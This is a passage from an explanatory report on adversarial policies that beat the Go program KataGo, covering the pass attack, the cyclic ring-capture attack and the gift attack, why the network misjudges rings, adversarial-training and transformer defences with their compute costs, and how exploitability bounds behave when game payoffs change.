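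Programs that seem nearly perfect can still often choose wrong moves. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a study of Awari, a board game small enough for researchers to compute perfect play. In that study, two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

### Exploitability when games are won or lost

Exploitability is not a very informative measure of a program like KataGo. As Timbers and colleagues pointed out for chess, a strong program that loses to one line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

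KataGo is nearly as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, whose exploitability is 1 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second, so games cannot be tied. An opponent that plays each colour equally often and wins a share $w$ of its games therefore averages $2w-1$. The agent's exploitability, averaged over the two colours, is at least that much. For KataGo, $w=0.973$ gives a lower bound of 0.946.

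Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had some weakness and asked how hard it would be to find one. They measured the adversary's win rate and the computation it needed for training and play. They also checked whether weaker players could beat the adversary, because otherwise simply training a stronger Go program would count as an attack on KataGo.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents altered what the agent observed. In 2022, for example, Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly by adding two well-chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker able to add moves could more easily make KataGo resign.

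The attack on Go programs followed a different approach, which Gleave and colleagues had introduced in 2020 with simulated robots. The attacker trains an adversarial policy, an opponent that can act only as an ordinary player in the same game. The robots performed below human level, and an adversary could often win just by causing small changes in a robot's actions. A Go adversary has a harder task, because it can only place stones or pass.

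The Go adversary had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect the network's weights. KataGo stayed fixed throughout. The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than copy it.

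The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as approximate best response (ABR) did with its targets. These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search but underestimate its strength when it searches. A more accurate version ran KataGo's whole search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the adversary was trained with the faster version. KataGo was also a stronger target than the one ABR faced, Timbers and colleagues' AlphaZero, whose strength relative to humans is less certain.

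A randomly initialized adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so it began training against an early, weak version. It moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50% and later 75%. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, it faced KataGo with gradually more search visits per move.

They trained two main adversaries, which win in different ways. The table compares the computation used to train the adversaries and KataGo, measured in days on one V100 graphics processor.

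| | Pass adversary | Cyclic adversary | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | At least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's computation | 0.13% | 14% | 100% |
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |

The cyclic adversary's games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched deeply in many of them. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

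### Winning by passing

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. The game ends when both players pass in turn. Under the rules KataGo used, players score their stones on the board and the empty areas that border only their own colour.

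Like ABR's attack on a Go agent, the pass adversary exploits the difference between computer and human scoring. It secures one corner and scatters stones through the areas that KataGo controls. Human players would remove these stones as dead. KataGo estimates that it is far ahead, so it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game with its stray stones still on the board. The areas around those stones border both colours and count for neither player, so the adversary wins on the points from its corner.

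This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the 3 in which it didn't pass. After its last move in these games, KataGo always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's small network predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions are not too hard for a neural network to judge.

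A small amount of search defeats the pass adversary. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. An adversary that accurately predicted KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. Forbidding KataGo to pass until passing can't change the result also defeats the attack. With this rule, KataGo won every game against the adversary. Its strength in ordinary play hardly changed, as it won 46% of games against the unmodified version.

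### Capturing a ring of stones

The researchers then repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The new adversary learned the cyclic attack, which wins by capturing a large group. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explanation of the research, gives a recipe for human players that follows the same plan:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong.
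2. KataGo surrounds the small group. Its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside, so that the ring can't connect to KataGo's other stones.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one by one. KataGo often plays elsewhere instead of defending.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty and removes the entire ring.

The ring is usually large enough to decide the game. KataGo could save it by capturing some of the stones around it or connecting it to another group.

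Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small group that looked dead, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the KataGo stones around that group. KataGo could have saved those stones until the adversary played move 189. The researchers think that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a saving move.

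KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimate changes more slowly and is less extreme. Among smaller boards, the adversary builds rings only on those that are at least 12 by 12, which are also the only sizes on which it wins.

### How much search would KataGo need?

The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. "Modified" means that KataGo had the passing rule.

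| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unmodified | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Modified | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unmodified | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unmodified | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unmodified | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two results come from only 50 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the last runs from about 58% to 83%, so the difference between 1 million and 10 million visits could be chance. The fall in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance, so more search does help KataGo. But 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

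Search helps so slowly partly because it relies on the network it is supposed to correct. Suppose only one move saves the ring, and the network gives that move a probability of 0.1% but rates every move as equally certain to win. The formula above then divides visits in proportion to the network's probabilities, so the saving move gets about four of the search's 4,096 visits. The search will prefer that move only after it has followed the other moves far enough to reach the capture, which lowers their estimated chances of winning.

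Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win the game. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

The final adversary had trained against deeper searches and set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in a sample of the earlier games. When the researchers gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

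The adversary did no better when its own search went beyond 600 visits. Its advantage seems to come from having learned which positions KataGo misjudges rather than from looking further ahead.

### Who can beat whom

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both adversaries, winning by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic one. The team also opened the cyclic adversary to the public on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. In these games the adversary's search still modeled its opponents as KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

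Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles become less common in games like Go as the players get stronger, but this one exists despite KataGo's great strength.

People can learn the cyclic attack too. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose. And he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each used 100,000 visits.

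The trained adversary did much worse than Pelrine against programs other than KataGo. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, which often differed from the moves these programs played. Even so, a beginner would normally win no games against them. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the research team calculates that a player who wins 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world.

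David Wu, KataGo's main developer, reports in the same discussion that he checked test positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged rings. He suggests that the programs share the error but tend to play different moves earlier in the game, which can disrupt an attack fitted to KataGo's play. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

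### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu's explanation starts from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone over many layers. Wu suspects that it counts liberties in roughly this way, adding each stone's own liberties to the total carried over from the stones before it.

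Counting liberties along a chain of stones works when the chain has two ends. If the chain has four liberties, the count reaches four at the far end and stops. A ring has no end, so the count continues past its starting point and includes the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties appears to have eight after two laps and twelve after three, so the network rates it as safe. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because a few layers of the network can cover the whole shape and such rings are very common in training.

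A correct method would be harder to learn because it would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so the simpler method is almost always right and training does little to correct it. He is over 70% confident in the general explanation.

Self-play also tends to preserve the error. Both sides use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to use dozens of moves to attack it. CFR, by contrast, works through the whole game, so it would calculate the value of such an attack even if neither player had been choosing it.

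Experiments on individual positions support the idea that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The ring is complete in one position and broken in the other, but the safety of every group and the best next move are the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubted that rings were the whole explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that the error disappears when he breaks the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, and that the error doesn't depend on whether the liberties lie inside or outside.

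The researchers also looked inside the network, where each layer contains 256 grids of numbers, with one number for every point on the board. Two or three grids in the 26th layer changed across the whole board when a ring was broken, but hardly changed when the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken. A later version of KataGo, trained partly on positions with rings, differed from the older one in the same grids. The error may begin in an earlier layer, since the two versions already differed noticeably around layer 21. The researchers suggest altering the grids directly to test whether they cause the misjudgement.

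Convolution is unlikely to be the only cause. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program the researchers built on a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers, is also vulnerable. The rarity of rings in self-play could affect either kind of network. After a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games began to start from positions with rings, Wu saw its estimates for many of these positions change dramatically within two months. However, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat the retrained networks.

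The adversary's training history also suggests that the weakness with rings is part of a wider problem with judging large groups. Partway through training, the adversary beat a version of KataGo that used no search by capturing large groups that were running out of liberties, and most of these groups were not rings. Go programs also have trouble with ladders, long zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. KataGo's developers dealt with ladders by adding a hand-written calculation to the network's input, but this kind of fix is possible only for known weaknesses.

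### Was the contest fair?

Critics of the pass attack point out that KataGo would have won under human rules, so a person in its position might reasonably pass. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured for. It trained on many sets of rules, and the set used in these games appeared in training at least as often as any other. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and the researchers had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass more like a human.

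This reply shows that the pass attack exposes a real error in the network. But the attack fails when KataGo uses even a small amount of search, so it reveals little about KataGo in normal use.

The cyclic attack doesn't depend on how players treat dead stones, because the adversary captures the ring before scoring. The margins are also large. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight games against KataGo with 10 million visits, and the adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points. Pelrine won on KGS under the server's standard conditions for human players.

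The cyclic adversary's success didn't depend on the researchers restricting when KataGo could pass, since it won slightly more often against the unmodified program. The restriction did create a new weakness, which a separate adversary learned to exploit. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player fills one allows the other to capture. The right choice is to pass, but the modified KataGo has to play and loses its stones.

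KataGo's search with 10 million visits ran 1,024 threads in parallel to finish the games in a reasonable time. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make a program weaker, so the 72% win rate may overstate how well the attack works against a search of that size. The games with 4,096 visits used a single thread.

Finally, the adversary could query KataGo's network without limit and trained on a million games, far more preparation than a human opponent gets. An equilibrium strategy in poker would keep its guarantee even against such an opponent. But Pelrine learned the attack from records of the adversary's games against KataGo, and used it to beat a program on KGS without access to that program's network.

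## Can training or a new architecture remove the weakness in Go?

Neither training nor a new architecture has removed the weakness so far. A Go program can learn to defeat a particular adversary with little compute, but new adversaries trained against the improved program have still won a large share of their games. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the cyclic attack, in which an adversary captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. The first was training on hand-built positions with rings, which KataGo's developers had already introduced. The second alternated rounds of attack and defence, and the third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer.

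The new adversaries had the same grey-box access to their targets as the original adversary had to KataGo. Each used 600 visits per move and started training from an earlier adversary's network, which took much less compute than starting from random weights.

### Training on hand-built positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. The network learns from the results which rings are in danger. *Early adversarial training* reports that after five months, KataGo playing without search won 94% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. The June 2022 network had lost every such game.

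The researchers then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year. A new cyclic adversary still won 65% of its games against the network from that month at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to specialise.

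A different adversary started from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to capture rings. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although KataGo is superhuman from about 64. It used a new method, the gift attack:

1. The adversary keeps a surrounded group in KataGo's territory. With correct play, KataGo will eventually capture it.
2. KataGo plays a pointless stone nearby that lets the adversary capture two stones at once.
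3. KataGo now needs to capture one stone back. But doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the "positional superko" rule forbids.
4. The adversary uses its next move to make the surrounded group permanently safe.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 onwards, KataGo offered its opponent harmless gifts. At move 344, a gift saved a large group that KataGo should have captured. KataGo made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366, which decided the game.

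KataGo's network receives the superko rule and the moves it forbids as inputs. The gift would have gained nothing even without that rule. Wu found that older networks also misjudge these positions, so the training on cyclic positions probably didn't cause the weakness. More search helps KataGo much more against this attack than against the cyclic attacks.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 processor-days retraining an older adversary against the new network. The retrained adversary learned to build larger rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

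Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned to carry out all three attacks against the December 2023 network. The attack with larger rings worked on his third attempt, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The earlier cyclic attack took him over 20 attempts at 512 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used no search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-built positions cover only attacks that people already know about. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the June 2022 network. Each round had two stages:

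1. The program trained against the latest adversary, which stayed fixed. These games made up 18% of the total, and the program played the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength.
2. Once the program's win rate stopped rising, it stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it.

After nine rounds, the program could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play Go badly. The program also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any human.

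The ninth adversary was trained against the final program, which was not then trained against that adversary. The adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

That adversary had developed alongside the program through all nine rounds. To test attacks developed without that history, the researchers trained two more adversaries without access to the program's earlier versions. One again started from the version of the original adversary that didn't yet capture rings, but it still learned a cyclic attack. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits after using about 5% as much computation as the program.

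This adversary gets the program to join parts of the ring with "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. These joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. The program connects the joint when it should capture some of the surrounding stones, and it loses the whole ring on the next move.

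The other outside adversary opens by passing several times and won 91% of its games at 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training* suggests that the passes may lead to positions unlike those in the program's training, or may suit the adversary's way of playing. Changing one of KataGo's settings for passing defeats this adversary, but the researchers expect that training against the changed program would have produced a different one.

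When the program searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits, one outsider won only 4% of its games and the other 5%. Searching more than the program doesn't fully explain their wins when it used 512 visits. When the researchers reduced these two and the gift adversary to 64 visits, they still won between 55% and 91% of their games. With no search, they won between 13% and 29%.

The ninth adversary beat the program at 4,096 visits and at much higher visit counts, so the outsiders' failure at 4,096 doesn't show that the program is safe there. An attack that stops improving in training may also not have reached its limit. The original adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

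### Why beating each new adversary is not enough

An agent can learn to beat every new opponent without becoming less exploitable. Suppose an agent in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, where results involving Scissors count double, starts by always playing Rock. An adversary learns to play Paper, so the agent switches to Scissors. The adversary replies with Rock, the agent switches to Paper, the adversary replies with Scissors and the agent returns to Rock. Over each cycle, the agent's exploitability goes from 1 to 2, stays at 2 and then returns to 1.

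The Go program avoided this cycle because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. But it learned to resist only attacks close to those it had seen. All nine adversaries captured rings of stones, differing mainly in the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the others by capturing the inner group first, but the network didn't generalise in this way.

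Some methods keep a population of strategies and train against a mixture of them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in 2017, works as follows:

1. Play every strategy in one player's population against every strategy in the other's, and record the average results in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game that this table describes. It gives the probability of choosing each strategy.
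3. Train a best response to each player's mixture, add it to the other player's population and repeat.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, suppose both populations start with only Rock. PSRO adds Paper, and the equilibrium of the game restricted to Rock and Paper is to always play Paper. The best response to Paper is Scissors. With all three actions available, the equilibrium is 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, and no new response wins anything against it.

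The argument that PSRO converges applies to two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies. If neither player's best response improves on the current result, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, at least one best response is a strategy not yet in that player's population. A best response can always be deterministic, and there are finitely many deterministic strategies, so the process must eventually stop. The best responses at each step also give the NashConv of the current mixtures.

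This argument gives no practical guarantee in Go, because the game has too many deterministic strategies for the process to finish in a practical amount of time, and a trained network only approximates a best response.

A mixture also helps only if its members have different weaknesses. If each of ten programs loses 90% of its games to a different attack and never loses to the other nine attacks, an attacker who doesn't know which program it faces wins only 9% of the time. But the ninth adversary could beat every version of the program from the nine rounds, so choosing among those versions at random would have provided little protection. PSRO would still need to train a program that can withstand the attack.

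Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible defence, along with DeepNash, the program that used Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD) to learn Stratego, a board game with hidden information. They tested neither method in Go, so their work doesn't show whether either would find and remove the cyclic weakness.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence used a vision transformer to test Wu's suspicion that the error comes from convolutional layers, which combine information only from neighbouring points. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, says they hoped this would help the program judge large rings.

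*Vision transformer* describes a 16-layer transformer trained through self-play, using 563 processor-days. The paper estimates that the transformer played slightly below the level of the best human at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536. It reports that the transformer won two of three games against professionals and lost the other largely because of a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had dealt with that opening by training on hand-built positions, which the transformer's training didn't include.

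The transformer was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 processor-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack.

A deeper transformer might do better, since 16 layers may be too few to judge the whole board, but the program's failures on smaller boards suggest that depth is not the main problem. The adversary still beat it on 13 by 13 boards, and the researchers built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board that the program misjudged even with 512 visits.

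Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network in the same way as the transformer to compare the two. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust. Both networks became more vulnerable as they became stronger. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network, which suggests that the weakness it exploited isn't specific to transformers.

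*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the original adversary than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that this hybrid still misjudges some ring positions. Its results against the original adversary also don't show how it would do against one trained to beat it.

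Changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think a likely cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against copies of itself.

### Comparing the cost of attack and defence

We can learn little from an adversary's win rate unless we also know how much computation was used to train it. A copy of the program would win half its games against the original without revealing any weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore define training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the program. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount, because another attack may need less computation.

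The table gives the total computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversaries it started from. The original adversary's share is 10% here, down from 14% in Wang and colleagues' earlier figures, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took more computation.

| Program | Adversary | Adversary's win rate (program's visits) | Adversary's processor-days | Share of the program's computation |
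|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 3,671 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 7,337 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,401 | 5% |
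| After nine rounds | Opens by passing | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 2,434 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 2,632 | 467% |

The percentages in the last column can mislead in both directions. Most of KataGo's computation went into learning to play Go rather than defending against attacks. Its training used about 10,400 processor-days between December 2022 and December 2023. If 0.3% of that went into games that started from rings, the defence used only about 31 processor-days. Retraining the cyclic adversary took another 1,098 processor-days, about 35 times as many as the defence.

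The nine rounds were similarly unbalanced, with 282 processor-days spent training the program and 5,114 spent training the adversaries, about 18 times as much. The 5% figure for the bamboo-joint adversary is its 1,401 processor-days as a share of the program's 28,296. That 28,296 includes KataGo's original training and all the adversaries used in the defence.

Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less work than finding a new one. But the defender has to find the attacks too, because it can't train against an attack it doesn't have. An attacker can also wait until the program is finished, and it needs only one attack that works.

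The percentage for the transformer overstates how much computation the attack required, because most of the adversary's computation went into learning to beat KataGo. Adapting the adversary to the transformer took 409 processor-days, about 73% of the computation used to train the transformer.

The adversary with larger rings won most of its games against KataGo even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move, which is over 200 times the adversary's computation. About half of an adversary's 600 visits per move run the target's network, and the rest run its own much smaller one, so each move takes roughly as much computation as 300 visits by the target. When the target uses 512 visits, the two sides use similar amounts of computation.

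### How much harder did the attacks become?

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. No adversary's win rate against the defended networks matched the original adversary's 97% at 4,096 visits. Some attacks worked only against shallow search, and one relied on building almost the same shape every time. *Beyond the Board* reports that finding the new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo.

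The compute needed to adapt an adversary didn't rise steadily, however. Retraining the original to beat the May 2023 network took 1,155 processor-days. Adapting the resulting adversary took 1,098 processor-days for the December 2023 network but only 293 for the May 2024 one. The researchers think the December attack took longer partly because its training progressed in many small steps and partly because it happened to settle on a narrow strategy. The drop in May 2024 therefore doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker, but it also gives no sign that the added positions had made new attacks take much more compute.

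Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a program makes mistakes that a person would avoid. They call a program human-robust if an ordinarily skilled player, without knowing what happens next, could not take over at any point in a game and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur could stop the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring, and the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

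The researchers think adversarial training could still work with faster attack algorithms. Finding attacks took most of the computation in the nine rounds, so faster algorithms would let a program train against many more adversaries. The researchers also suggest a different defence, in which the program keeps learning while people use it, so that an attacker no longer faces a fixed target.

### KataGo's newer networks

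The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the researchers didn't test them because that would have required adapting their software.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. A note of 15 September 2026 on KataGo's training website describes training with the new transformer models as fast and healthy. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says in its undated announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo's strongest transformer gives significantly better analysis at almost the same speed.

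These reports cover ordinary playing strength and don't include tests against trained adversaries. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume the new design has solved the problem. But that program was much weaker than KataGo and had never trained on hand-built ring positions. If KataGo still uses those positions, its new networks combine two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately.

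## What happens to an equilibrium strategy when the game changes?

An equilibrium strategy stays hard to exploit if the game's payoffs change only slightly and nothing else changes. If no payoff in a two-player zero-sum game changes by more than $d$, a strategy's exploitability rises by at most $2d$. A similar bound applies when the deck changes, but in no-limit hold'em it is usually too loose to be useful. No such bound exists if the new game gives the players extra actions or information. These results are mathematical. A 2026 experiment tested poker programs under five rule changes, but it didn't measure exploitability, and most of the programs were very simple.

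### Changing the payoffs

Suppose an agent's strategy $\sigma_1$ has exploitability $e$ in the old game, whose value is $v$. Against any opponent, the agent then averages at least $v-e$. Now someone alters the payoffs, but none of them by more than $d$. An average can't move further than the numbers that go into it, so the average result of every pair of strategies also changes by at most $d$. This has two consequences:

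- The agent's worst-case average in the new game is at least $v-e-d$.
- The value of the new game, which is the most that any strategy can guarantee, is at most $v+d$.

The agent's new exploitability is the gap between the new value and its worst-case average, so

$$\varepsilon'(\sigma_1)\le(v+d)-(v-e-d)=e+2d$$

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version for any number of players, whether or not the payoffs sum to zero. If no player can gain more than $e$ by changing strategy alone in the old game, none can gain more than $e+2d$ in the new one. The paper studies games whose payoffs researchers have to estimate with a simulator, so the old game is the estimate and the new one is the real game. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) applies the idea to games with several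 moves and shows that using the game tree to estimate payoffs gives a tighter limit.

Exploitability can rise by the full $2d$. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, which both pay 0 whatever the opponent does. Always choosing A is optimal. If A's payoff falls by $d$ and B's rises by $d$, the agent gets $2d$ less than it would by choosing B.

Exploitability usually rises by less than the limit. When the agent that has solved ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors plays Rock-Paper-Scissors+ instead, its exploitability rises from 0 to only 1/3. The largest change in any payoff is 1, so the limit is 2, but no strategy in that game can have an exploitability above 2 anyway.

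Two corrections tighten the limit. First, both games have a value of 0, so the value can't have risen by $d$, which reduces the limit to 1. Second, multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which strategies are best, so the agent's strategy is also an equilibrium of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with every win worth 1.5 points. The payoffs in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ differ from that game's by at most 0.5, which reduces the limit to 0.5.

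### Which changes matter

The remaining gap arises because the limit treats all payoffs alike, even though some changes help the opponent and others hurt the opponent. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, derive a limit that accounts for this difference. They study contests between an attacker and a defender of a computer network, where estimating a single payoff can take many simulator runs.

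For each opponent action $b$, let $\delta(b)$ be the change in what $b$ wins on average against the agent's strategy. If the old strategies were an exact equilibrium, the most the opponent can gain by switching strategy in the new game is at most

$$\max_b\delta(b)-\sum_b\sigma_2(b)\,\delta(b)$$

where $\sigma_2$ is the opponent's old equilibrium strategy. In the move to Rock-Paper-Scissors+, an opponent's Rock now wins 2 instead of 1 from the agent's Scissors, which the agent plays a third of the time, so $\delta(\text{Rock})=1/3$. Paper now loses 2 to Scissors, so $\delta(\text{Paper})=-1/3$. For Scissors, the extra win against Paper cancels the extra loss to Rock. The average of the three is 0, so the limit is 1/3, the agent's true exploitability.

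Lanier and colleagues compared their limit on exploitability with the standard one in 240 runs on artificial games with 21 strategies per player. Their limit averaged a quarter of the standard one. The standard limit was typically 11.4 times the true exploitability, and theirs was 2.3 times.

They also count how many payoffs can affect the result. If each player's equilibrium strategy mixes only 2 of the 21 strategies, only 80 of the 441 pairs of strategies matter. The other 361 pairs occur only if both players deviate from the equilibrium at once, so a rule change that affected only those pairs would leave the equilibrium intact. In one of their games, the players mix 12 strategies each, and 360 pairs matter.

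The limit helps us understand errors, but it isn't a practical test to run before using an agent, because calculating it requires the true payoffs. These are known when someone changes the rules of poker, but finding the largest $\delta(b)$ still means searching all of the opponent's strategies, which is about as much work as calculating the agent's new exploitability directly.

### A small change can produce a very different equilibrium

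The limits above apply to the agent's results. The equilibrium strategy can still change completely, because small changes in payoffs can create or remove equilibria, as Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note. Suppose option A has a payoff of 0.01 and option B has a payoff of 0, so a perfect player always chooses A. If A's payoff falls by 0.02, a perfect player always chooses B, but an agent that keeps choosing A gets only 0.01 less per game.

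*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example, a biased form of Rock-Paper-Scissors. The table shows how often the row player wins.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Paper | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Scissors | 0% | 70% | 50% |

The equilibrium is now 20% Rock, 50% Paper and 30% Scissors, but a perfect player still wins half the time, as in the ordinary game. An agent that plays each action a third of the time does worst against Rock, which wins (50 + 20 + 100)/3 ≈ 56.7% of games. The agent's exploitability is therefore only 6.7 percentage points, although it plays Paper much less often than the equilibrium does. The general limit is 60 points, twice the largest change from the ordinary game.

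The difference between an old strategy and the new equilibrium is therefore a poor measure of how much a rule change has hurt an agent. The agent may lose little even if it plays very differently from the new equilibrium, and it may lose a lot from a slight difference that arises in very large pots.

### Changing the deck

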